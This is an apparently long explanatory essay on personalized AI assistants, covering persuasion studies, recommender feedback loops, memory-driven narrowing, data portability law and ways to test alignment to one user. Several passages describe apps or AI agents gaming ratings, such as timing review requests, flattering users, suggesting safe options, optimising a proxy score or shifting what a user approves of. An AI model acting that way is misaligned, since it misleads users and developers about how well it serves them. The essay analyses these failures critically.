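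In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third's had no such information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent and useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Using the chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from other humans, which is closer to a change in what they want.

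The trial could easily have missed small effects, because the researchers designed it to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. The covert persuasion effect was about a ninth of that. But other work that Akbulut and colleagues summarize also suggests that personalization has only modest effects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion, tailoring arguments to the person mattered less than the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health, though they came to see it more as a friend than a tool.

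### How much the small effects prove

These results count against the idea that any slanted system quickly reshapes its users. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of living with a fitted model for years. If the covert effect of 0.034 built up steadily, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations in a year, more than half the effect of the open conversation. But it could just as easily fade between remarks. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear growth, but the effect was so small that the surveys would probably have missed any.

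The studies were also limited in what they measured. Most covered political opinions or feelings toward the chatbot, and none tested whether people had come to want different things in their daily lives. It is hard to say whether those everyday wants would be easier or harder to change than political opinions. News, friends and party loyalty help to hold a political opinion in place, and few such forces act on Maya's taste in dinner. But she can judge the noodles from experience, which she can't do with a policy she has never lived under.

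None of these studies trained a chatbot on each user's own reactions, the arrangement that looks most worrying in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Their results are also a reason to look beyond the average effect. If an app moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, which even an experiment with 3,160 people could not reliably distinguish from zero.

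## How users become tied to a past self or to one provider

An app can keep Maya in her old habits without changing what she wants, because it controls which options she sees. Its records then reflect her choices among options the app had already narrowed. Those records also make it harder for her to leave, since a rival app would have to start without them.

### A record that narrows by itself

Suppose the app shows Maya a noodle shop and a curry house side by side for 100 orders. She picks noodles 60 times and curry 40. The app treats noodles as the safer suggestion and from then on shows her only the noodle shop. She is hungry and likes noodles well enough, so she orders them every time.

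| Orders so far | Noodles | Curry | Noodles as a share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 300 | 260 | 40 | 87% |

If the app offered both noodles and curry tomorrow, she would still pick curry four times in ten. The app has learned nothing about her taste since the hundredth order, because it hasn't offered her curry since then. Its predictions seem more accurate, though, because she chose noodles 60% of the time when she had a choice and has ordered them 100% of the time since. If she came to prefer curry, the app couldn't tell from her orders, and reward lock-in would result without anyone having designed it.

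Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a stronger version of this loop, in which the suggestions also change the user. In their simulation, the user's interest $\mu_t(a)$ in an item $a$ moves each time the system shows it:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{after no click} \end{cases}$$

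Here $\delta(a)$ is a small number specific to the item. When it is positive, clicks increase the user's interest, which leads to more clicks. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they can drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They compared five ways of choosing what to show. A system with perfect information about the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn from clicks, and random suggestions did so most slowly. More accurate prediction, the goal of most work on personalization, therefore made the problem worse. But the simulation leaves out the boredom that real people feel.

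More recent simulations start from real records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. The simulated users accepted a suggestion with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, and the recommender retrained periodically. When the researchers followed users over time, variety fell with every recommender they tested, even though users who accepted more suggestions often seemed to have more varied tastes at the end of the simulation.

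It isn't clear how much of that decline the recommenders caused. The probability of accepting suggestions mostly affected how varied users' choices were at the start, and had little effect on the later decline. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own past favorites, which might have narrowed their choices even without recommenders.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 25,000 shoppers over 15 rounds of suggestions, choices and retraining. Newer recommenders, which generate a code for each item they suggest, still narrowed the range of products shoppers saw, but less than older ones that score items from a fixed list. Larger models were better at continuing to show niche products.

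### Narrower answers from assistants with memory

A stored preference can have a similar effect in chat assistants, even though they don't have a fixed menu. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took preferences from 1,000 real conversations and wrote an open-ended question for each. The question was about the same kind of thing in a different situation, so the preference was relevant but didn't dictate the answer. They asked six models each question ten times and counted the substantially different answers.

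With a memory system, the number of different answers fell by 25% on average. GPT-6 Sol gave 3.7 different answers in ten tries without memory and 2.2 with a system called mem0. Models gave essentially the same answer all ten times on about a third of questions with memory, compared with 6% without it. Giving a model the user's whole history instead left variety about the same on average, so the narrowing seems to come from how memory systems select and condense that history. Simple changes a user could make did not restore variety to its level without memory.

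Some of this narrowing may be welcome, since a person who hates horror films doesn't need to hear about them. The study also tested only a single round of questions and did not check whether the narrower answers become new memories that narrow later answers further. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that persistent memory could carry such a loop from one conversation to the next, while the user sees the conversation but perhaps not the stored profile. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity at the population level after releases of new GPT versions. The timing is consistent with a loop between people and models, but it is weak evidence about any one user.

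### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is for the app to keep offering alternatives, though whether this helps depends on how it counts Maya's orders. If it had shown her both restaurants one time in ten during the last 200 orders, she would have had 20 real choices and picked noodles in about 12 of them.

| What the app did during the last 200 orders | Share of noodles it infers after 300 |
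|---|---|
| Showed only noodles and counted every order equally | 87% |
| Showed only noodles and halved the weight of old orders every 100 orders | 94% |
| Showed both one time in ten and counted every order | 84% |
| Showed both one time in ten and counted only orders where she had a choice | 60% |

Only the last method recovers her actual taste, and it requires the app to store what it offered as well as what she bought. It is also slow, because an estimate from 20 choices could easily be off by 20 percentage points. If the alternatives are things she dislikes, she also gets worse suggestions. Jiang and colleagues add that random exploration can backfire by helping a system find the items a user will get hooked on. They recommend adding new items steadily and limiting how often any one item appears, which would mean sometimes hiding a favorite. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*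 (2026) objects that systems usually diversify behind the scenes, so users have no say in it. Maya's app could label one suggestion "something you haven't had lately".

Discounting old data is standard advice for a person whose tastes change, but the table shows that it can make a loop worse. Maya had a choice only in her oldest 100 orders, and discounting gives those the least weight. Discounting works when people are free to show that they have changed.

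Asking the user is quicker. "Do you still like curry?" takes five seconds to answer and could correct what an app inferred from 200 misleading orders. But questions take up attention, and people's answers have their own biases, so the app should probably ask about something it hasn't offered in a long time, rather than asking every evening.

A reset gives the user the most control but discards the most information. Maya would erase the record of her noodle habit, but also of her nut allergy and address. Resets can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that turning memory off does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may form new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on. To remove a saved fact completely, the user has to delete it from memory and from every chat, file or connected app that contains it. A better design would let Maya reset one topic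 or tell the app to ignore everything from last winter.

### What a user can take elsewhere

Switching to another provider is a kind of reset, and how severe it is depends on what the user can carry across.

| What the old provider holds | Does it work elsewhere? | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs of chats, choices and corrections | Yes, any provider can process them again | Little, if the logs include the options on offer |
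| Memory profile | Yes, as ordinary text | Whatever the summary left out, often including dates and context |
| Adapter | Only with the same base model | Everything, if the new provider uses another model |
| Personal reward model | Sometimes | Accuracy, if the new model writes differently |

If the new model's weight matrices have a different shape from the old one's, the software cannot add the adapter to them. If the shapes match, the same position in the matrix will still mean something else, so the adjustments would be close to noise. The eight numbers per user in Sui and colleagues' system would be easy to copy, but they are useless without the provider's shared bank of components. *MemOS* (2025), which proposes a common system for managing AI memory, lists making memory held in one model's weights usable by other models as a future aim.

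A standalone personal reward model is easier to move between providers because it can score text from any source. One that stores only the user's component of a shared model is like an adapter in that it depends on the model it was trained with. It is safer for users to take their original comparisons, since a new provider can use records such as "she preferred this draft to that one" to train whatever model it has.

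Even if a user's profile transfers intact to another provider, the new system may not apply it well. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but performed poorly when they had to act on it.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose Maya has corrected her assistant $N$ times over a year, each correction takes $m$ minutes, a fraction $r$ of them survive the move, and the new assistant acts on a fraction $s$ of those. The time she needs to teach it the rest is

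$$C = N(1 - rs)\,m.$$

With 400 corrections at half a minute each and no way to transfer them, $C$ is 200 minutes. If three quarters transfer and the new assistant acts on 60% of those, 180 corrections work at once and she has to repeat the other 220, which takes 110 minutes. If the new assistant saved her two minutes a day, she would recover that time in 55 days instead of 100. Import tools therefore help considerably, but they don't bring $C$ close to zero unless the new assistant also acts on the corrections it receives.

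The formula leaves out the mistakes Maya has to put up with before she notices and corrects them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that the loss can also be psychological when an assistant holds intimate disclosures. But the formula overstates the loss if, say, 100 of the old corrections describe tastes Maya no longer has, because she is better off without them.

When an app has narrowed a user's choices, the record of those choices makes switching to a rival look worse than it is. After 200 orders from a menu with only noodles on it, Maya's old app seems to predict her taste perfectly. A rival that offers both restaurants and predicts noodles will be wrong four times in ten, so it looks much less accurate on the usual measure. If she stays with the old app for that reason, its owner has less incentive to pay for any of the remedies. Transferring her profile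 to a new assistant may also carry over the feedback loop, because without a record of what else was on the menu, the assistant will treat "always orders noodles" as a firm preference.

Lock-in is still far from complete. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different ones for different tasks. Using several assistants weakens any one provider's hold but leaves each assistant with information about only part of the user's life. Maya's work assistant would have no record that she had stayed late, nor would her dinner app have the reason she was too tired to cook.

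### Export and import tools in late 2026

The large providers compete for one another's users and have made switching much easier. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user can request a ZIP file that contains their conversations in a machine-readable format and a viewer for searching them. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the link for an export requested in ChatGPT's settings expires after 24 hours. People with Business or Enterprise accounts can't export their data themselves and have to ask whoever manages the workspace.

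OpenAI lets users view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but warns that the summary may omit details. Its help page on memory gives no procedure for exporting or importing memories, though users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers and copy the answer. *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a guide from the Taiwanese magazine *Business Next*, covers moving memories and conversations in both directions between ChatGPT and Claude.

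Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes how to move memories between assistants by copying and pasting. The user prompts the old assistant to list every stored memory, with dates and in the user's own words where possible, and pastes the result into Claude. To leave Claude, they ask it to write out its memories verbatim. Anthropic calls importing experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so Maya's rule about cooking on weeknights might be lost.

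Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes how users can paste in a summary written by their old assistant or upload their full chat history in ZIP files of up to 5 gigabytes. They can then search the old conversations and continue them in Gemini. A user who moves gives their history to a second company, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models.

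Copying and pasting relies on the old assistant to report its whole memory, and the user can't easily check that it has. The chat history is a better record of what the user said, although a new assistant still has to work out which parts matter. None of these procedures transfers an adapter or a reward model.

### What the law lets people take

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to receive the personal data they have "provided" to a company, in a machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. In 2017 guidance, European regulators interpreted "provided" to include data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not data it infers. Maya could take her orders and messages, but not the app's estimate of how much she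 likes noodles, though she could ask to see it under a separate right of access.

A memory profile may contain both what Maya said and what the AI inferred about her. "I want to cook on weeknights" is her own statement, while "prefers takeaway when stressed" is probably an inference. If the profile doesn't label which is which, it is unclear what she is entitled to take with her. This matters little in practice when the profile is readable text, because she can copy what she sees, but it matters more when the profile is stored as a string of numbers she can't read.

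The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. It requires them to give users free and continuous access to the data they provide or generate through their activity, and to give the same access to other companies that a user authorizes. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but the duty applies only to companies and services that the European Commission has designated. The Act does not specify whether data "generated through the activity" of a user includes a model's conclusions about that user, and one could argue it either way.

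In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them. But the duty to supply data in a portable format covers information obtained from the consumer. Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist inside AI systems that can output it. This might include an adapter, though a legal right to an adapter would not make it run on another model. Virginia's portability right covers data the consumer provided, while Connecticut's covers the personal data a company processes, which appears broader. Utah passed a stronger law in 2025 that requires services to work with one another, but it applies only to social media.

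The right to take one's data elsewhere is worth less if no other provider accepts it, and the GDPR does not require a new provider to do so. Google's import tools, which Sanglaji (2026) announced in March in *Make the switch*, were not available at the time in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where people have some of the strongest portability rights. Google has since extended them to British users (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). Effort is another obstacle. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) concedes that exporting data is cumbersome and that most people won't bother when the payoff is uncertain.

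### The provider's case

Providers can reasonably say that users stay because the service has become better for them. Sanglaji writes that the most helpful assistant is one that knows the user's preferences and past conversations. *The Memory Wars* (2025) is mostly about the risks of lock-in, but it also says that memory saves people effort in writing prompts and leaves them more satisfied. A good family doctor is also hard to replace, and few people would want the doctor to forget their history to keep the market competitive.

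*Beyond Provenance* (2026) presents an economic model in which any number of services can use a memory at once without depleting it, but the memory goes out of date unless the person and the platform keep refreshing it. In the model, portability and competition give people more access to memories now but shrink the stock of memories in the long run. A company may spend less on asking Maya good questions if a rival can import her answers the next day.

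This is a real drawback, and it is a reason to distinguish what she said from what the company worked out at its own expense, but it is a weak reason to withhold her own words. She can benefit from an AI knowing her and still be free to leave. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* makes this point to attract other companies' customers, telling them that the months they spent teaching another AI should not go to waste. Having fewer memories could also be an improvement if the lost ones were mostly out of date.

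### A log that outlives the model

In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen addresses this problem by proposing a system with a replaceable model and a permanent, append-only log, a file where new entries are added at the end and old ones are never changed. The log records, in chronological order, the user's statements, commands and their results, questions and answers, and documents the system has read. Because the log is complete, the user can retrain the model from it or switch to a better one at any time.

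This would make it matter much less to Maya that adapters don't transfer. She would take the log to a new provider, which would train its own adapter on it to replace the old one. Branwen would also have the new model write its own commentary on the user's messages at each major upgrade, so the old model's misreadings would not carry over, as they would with an imported memory profile.

The log could also help with the narrowing record if it includes what the app offered. Someone could find the point where curry disappeared from the menu and train only on the choices before it. They could also give more weight to the past year, or leave out a bad year, without deleting anything from the log. They couldn't do this with only a set of weights, because training has already mixed the evidence together.

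The log creates other problems, because retraining on years of text takes computing power and a single file with everything in it is an attractive target for thieves. Branwen doubts that ordinary people will run their own servers and expects the system to live on secure, encrypted machines in the cloud. Unless users can download the log in a documented format, the company that runs those machines, even if it were Branwen's own startup, would have the same hold over them as any other provider.

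A rule against altering old entries would also stop users from deleting them. Maya may want to delete every message about a former partner, and European law often gives her the right to do so. A workable log would have to allow deletions, and the provider would then have to retrain, because removing a message from the log does not remove its influence from an adapter already trained on it.

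## How alignment to one person can be tested without a known right answer

A complete log would let Maya change models whenever she liked, but she would still need to find out whether the new model served her better than the old one. She can't mark a model's suggestions right or wrong, because nobody has a list of the dinners she would choose after proper thought. Most researchers run an easier test of whether a model can predict what a person said or did on occasions that its data don't include.

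### Predicting answers the model has not seen

People contradict themselves, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match them every time. Researchers allow for this by putting the same questions to the same people again later. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer both times, and dividing the model's accuracy by it gives a normalized score:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{consistency}}$$

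A score of 1 means that the model matches people's answers as often as they match their own.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then filled in surveys. A language model used this material to predict the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, without seeing those answers. The participants answered the questions again two weeks later.

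The study has gone through several versions, so different figures circulate. The original normalized score was 85%, for simulations that used only interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) quotes 86%, which is for interviews and surveys together. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which is 69.4% accurate with interviews and 72.8% accurate with both sources. Dividing these by people's own consistency, 79.5%, gives normalized scores of 87% and 92%.

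*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a similar public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic choices. The researchers gave a model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from 16 experiments on common biases and a pricing study. Yes-or-no predictions were scored as right or wrong, and numerical predictions scored lower the larger the error, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The model's average accuracy was 71.7%. Dividing this by people's 81.7% consistency when they repeated the tasks gives a normalized score of about 88%.

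These scores sound close to perfect, but they give a model credit for knowing what people in general are like. Suppose a model is accurate 72% of the time, people are consistent 80% of the time, and always predicting the most common answer is right 68% of the time. The model's normalized score is 0.90, but the most common answer would score 0.85 without using any information about the individual. A better measure is how much of the gap between the population guess and the person's own consistency the model closes:

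$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{consistency} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{72 - 68}{80 - 68} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The table applies both measures to the current results of Park and colleagues.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalized score | Share of the individual gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
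| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

Interviews and surveys clearly helped here. But a simulation given only demographic facts, which contain almost no information about the individual, still reached three quarters of a perfect normalized score.

Consistency is not an upper limit on a model's accuracy either. If Maya ordered takeaway at random on 70% of evenings, any two of her evenings would match 58% of the time. A model that always predicted takeaway would be right 70% of the time, so its normalized score would be 0.70/0.58, or 1.21.

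### How much of a good score is personal

The results are worse when researchers ask people about unfamiliar things. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with the people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. They compared each person's answers with those of a simulation that had all of that person's earlier answers.

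| What the simulation had | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The correlation measures how well a simulation predicts who will answer higher and who lower, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might predict 3 for both, and a personal one might predict 3 and 5. Both simulations are off by one point for each person, but only the personal one gets the order right. An app that correctly ranked Maya as keener on cooking than her neighbor could still be wrong about whether she was keen enough to cook on a Tuesday.

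The simulations' answers were also closer to those of a simulation with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the opposite for simulations built from both interviews and surveys, which matched the person's own answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time. The difference might come from their newer model, the interviews, or questions that were closer to what people had already discussed. But in the same study, the personal information didn't help predict how people would behave in games with real money. The combined simulation's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's descriptions of themselves may be of limited use for predicting what they do when they have something to lose.

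Researchers can also mistake success at predicting groups for success at predicting individuals. People take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. Wang and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 simulations reproduced this effect fairly well on average. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their simulations' answers was 0.003. Across 12 such comparisons, the median correlation was 0.028.

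*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several other models on the same dataset. Accuracy was again between 68% and 72%, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations were much higher when calculated across all of one person's answers. A model can do well on that measure by learning which statements nearly everyone agrees with, so a high score is poor evidence of personalization.

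An average can also hide failures on unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on the user's posts. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for values drawn at random from a large population's scores. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. One smaller model did slightly better without the posts than with them. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but a developer should still report errors separately for users with unusual tastes.

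Some errors could even look like wisdom. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a disease with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused, but only 4% of their simulations did. Peng and colleagues also found that simulations gave more rational answers than people, and probably more socially acceptable ones. A simulated Maya who always wanted to cook might therefore seem to express the real Maya's considered intent, when she was only reproducing the base model's bias toward sensible choices. One check is to run the same simulation for users who have thought about their takeaways and are happy with them, because if it recommends cooking to them too, the preference isn't Maya's.

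### Preferences that depend on the situation

Maya's taste for noodles may depend on whether she is eating alone. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle preferences like this. It has 756 histories, each with eight past conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with one colleague and on computational methods with another. The user doesn't restate the preference in the new request, so the model has to work out which earlier conversations apply.

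A third of the histories include a conflicting preference from another situation, and another third include a preference the user has since reversed. Kim and colleagues split each preference into separate requirements. They measured precision, the share of the requirements a model stated that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct requirements that it stated. None of the ten models they tested exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

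The benchmark can score these answers because its creators wrote down each user's preference before generating the conversations. Maya's app developers could borrow the design by testing the app separately on evenings alone and evenings with friends, and by checking whether its answers change when she changes her mind. But nobody has written down Maya's preferences in advance, so the developers would still need something to check the app's answers against.

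### Why perfect prediction is not enough

If the developers judged by Maya's orders, they would choose a perfect predictor of her habits over the rule "always cooking", even though the rule matches 80 of her morning reviews and the predictor matches only 50.

They could instead hold back some of Maya's reviews and see whether the model predicts them. This is a much better target, but it needs its own baseline. A crude rule that she approves of cooking and regrets takeaway predicts 80 of the 100 reviews correctly, so a model that also gets 80 right may have learned nothing more. If Maya reviewed the same evenings again a month later and agreed with herself on 90, a model that got 85 right would have closed half the gap between the crude rule and her own consistency.

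A model that predicts all of Maya's reviews correctly has only been tested on dinners she actually ate. It might be wrong about whether she would be glad she ate the soup it suggests. To find out, someone has to let the model make suggestions and measure how she feels about the results.

### Asking the user

Unlike the unconscious patients discussed earlier, Maya can say what she thinks. The easiest way to find out is to ask for an immediate rating, such as a thumbs up when a suggestion appears. At seven in the evening, a rating measures how attractive the suggestion is to her while she is tired and hungry. That may be enough when she is choosing between two recipes. But the app can raise its ratings by offering noodles and telling her she has earned them.

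A delayed review measures whether the user is still glad after living with the result. The best delay depends on the goal. She knows how she slept by the next morning and what she spent by the end of the month, but by then she may not remember a particular day.

An app can raise its delayed ratings by choosing when to ask for them, even if its suggestions don't improve. Suppose Maya approves of 20 of her 70 takeaways, and the app predicts correctly four times in five whether she will approve. If it asks only about the takeaways it predicts she will approve of, it will ask about 16 that she approves of and 10 that she regrets. Her approval rate will appear to be 62%, when the true rate is 29%. Fixing a random schedule of reviews in advance prevents this if she answers most of them. If she tends to skip reviews on mornings when she feels bad, the measured rate will still be too high.

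The app could also favor safe suggestions. Few people regret eating toast, so an app that suggested it every night might get better reviews than one that helped Maya learn to cook but sometimes ruined her dinner. The app could even get better reviews by changing what she approves of, as it could under objectives that score a person's final judgment.

### Branwen's measures

*Guardian Angels* rejects public benchmarks for personal models. Branwen argues that the only meaningful evaluation follows one user over time, "scored by the one judge whose opinion counts", and suggests five measures.

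| Measure | What it captures | How a model could improve it without serving the user |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How surprising the model finds the user's actual words (lower is better) | Learn their stock phrases and email signature |
| Accuracy | How often it predicts the user correctly | Reproduce habits they regret |
| Endorsement rate | How often they approve of its work | Flatter them or attempt only safe tasks |
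| Edit distance on drafts | How much they change before sending | Write short, bland drafts |
| Regret per query | How much its bad decisions cost, relative to the questions it asks | Ask many trivial questions |

Edit distance usually means the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's draft into the final version. It is useful because people edit drafts anyway, so measuring it requires no extra effort from them. But a small edit can matter more than a large one. Changing "I can't come" to "I can come" takes two deletions, while rewriting a greeting might take twenty edits. A user may also leave a draft alone because they are tired or have stopped caring whether it sounds like them. To check for this, they could occasionally write their own version before seeing the model's and compare the two a week later.

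In decision theory, regret is the difference between the value of the best available choice and the value of the choice someone made. If Maya would have rated pasta at 8 and rates her noodles at 5, her regret is 3. But she didn't eat the pasta, so the 8 is a guess. A model can also lower the regret she reports by not telling her about better options, because she won't regret missing a soup recipe she doesn't know about.

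Branwen doesn't give a formula for regret per query. If it means total regret divided by the number of questions, a model with 10 units of regret can cut its score from 1 to 0.1 by asking 100 questions instead of 10. Reporting the regret and the number of questions separately would be safer. Branwen does treat taking up the user's time as a drawback, and expects the questions to decline to a few difficult ones a day. But the number of questions would also fall if the user gave up answering.

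For the prototype, Branwen plans to measure how well the model predicts recent comments that it hasn't trained on. AI agents could then search automatically for changes that improve this score. Choosing the right score is especially important in that case, because the agents would find ways to improve it whether or not these made the model more useful. Branwen also proposes a blinded comparison, in which several versions of the model predict the answer to a question and the worst predictor eventually drops out. If the questions were about what Branwen was glad to have done, the comparison would favor versions that predict endorsement.

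Branwen is right that strangers can't judge whether a model understands its user. But the user is not an impartial judge, particularly if they have spent a year building the model or are selling it. Blinding helps reduce this bias, and it would be worth using when measuring the endorsement rate too, so that users don't know which version wrote the draft they are approving.

### Language models as stand-in judges

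Maya won't review thousands of suggestions, so a developer may use a language model to judge them for her. This measures how good the suggestions are by the model's judgment, so its usefulness depends on how often the model's judgments match hers.

*CUPID* uses GPT-4o as such a judge, to decide whether a model's description of a preference matches the true one. Kim and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human annotators on 230 examples and found agreement of 0.769, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the annotators were also given the true preference, so this tested whether GPT-4o could compare two descriptions, which is much easier than knowing what a real user would think.

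The 73% agreement that Park and colleagues found between people and their simulations is more relevant, although it concerns survey answers rather than ratings of an AI's work. Suppose a judge correctly predicted 73% of Maya's yes-or-no reviews and its errors were random. If she approved of 80% of one app's suggestions and 60% of another's, the judge's predicted approval rates would be about 64% and 55%. The app she preferred would still score higher, but the 20-point difference would shrink to 9.

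Systematic errors in the judge are worse than random ones. If the judge has learned about Maya from the same orders as the app, both may overestimate how much she likes takeaway, and the judge will approve the app's mistakes. A judge that favours socially acceptable answers will reward an app for suggesting cooking to someone who doesn't want to cook. Training the app to satisfy the judge makes either problem worse, because the app learns to exploit the judge's errors.

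A developer could collect some real reviews and use them to correct the judge's average error. Wang and colleagues explain how much the judge's opinions can then add. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the user's, even an unlimited number of verdicts can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. So $n$ real reviews become worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

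reviews. With a correlation of 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found between people and their simulations, 100 of Maya's reviews would be worth about 104. With a correlation of 0.7 they would be worth 196. The developer should therefore measure the correlation before relying on the judge. Stand-in judges seem most useful for catching obvious failures, such as suggesting peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, where a judge with the user's records hardly needs to understand her.

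### A trial with one user

Doctors can test whether a treatment works for one patient by running a single-patient trial, in which the patient switches between two treatments in random order and records the results. Maya could test her app the same way, comparing the fitted model with a plain version that uses the same base model and screen design but none of her data.

1. Before starting, she writes down her goals, such as cooking on weeknights unless she has worked late, spending less and enjoying her dinner. She also rates 20 short descriptions of imaginary evenings, for example "worked until six, ordered noodles, slept badly".
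2. Software groups the coming weeks into pairs. In each pair it randomly assigns the fitted model to one week and the plain version to the other, without telling her which is which. Developers don't update either version during the trial.
3. Every evening goes on record, whether or not she follows the suggestion. A week later, she sees a neutral description of what she ate, what it cost and how she slept, and says whether she is glad of the choice. The software mixes up evenings from both versions.
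4. At the end, she rates the 20 imaginary evenings again, and the software counts how often she met her original goals under each version.

The main result is the difference between versions in the share of evenings she approves of. Random order prevents a busy month or a better noodle shop from systematically favoring one version. Counting every evening prevents the app from choosing which ones she reviews.

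Blinding will be imperfect, because a suggestion that mentions Maya's sister's pasta recipe obviously comes from the fitted model. The app could leave such details out, and she could guess each week which version she had, as a check on the blinding. If she nearly always guesses right, her hopes for the fitted model may have influenced her ratings.

Comparing Maya's judgements of the imaginary evenings before and after the trial shows whether her standards have changed. Suppose she approved of 4 of the 10 takeaway evenings before the trial and 8 afterwards. The fitted model might then win because it suggested more takeaway and she had come to approve of it. If it also did better on the goals she recorded beforehand, the change matters less. If it did worse on those goals, the two results conflict, and Maya should look at what the app told her before deciding which to accept. The trial can't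 show which version changed her standards, since she used both, and it can't detect a change that happened before it began.

### How long the trial would take

One person supplies few evenings, so only a large benefit is easy to detect. If the plain version leads to approval on a share $p_1$ of evenings and the fitted model on a share $p_2$, the number of evenings Maya needs with each version is about

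$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

With 7.84 in the formula, she has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula treats every evening as independent, but evenings in the same week tend to be similar because she is busy or ill for days at a time. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between evenings in the same week, she needs about 60% more evenings.

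| Approval, plain and fitted | Total evenings if independent | Total with similar evenings in each week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 72 | about 115 (four months) |
| 50% and 65% | 334 | about 535 (a year and a half) |
| 50% and 60% | 770 | about 1,230 (over three years) |

Few people would keep this up for three years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model. Pooling short trials from many users would show sooner whether the fitted models help on average. The results would be weaker evidence about Maya, who might be one of the users the models harm.

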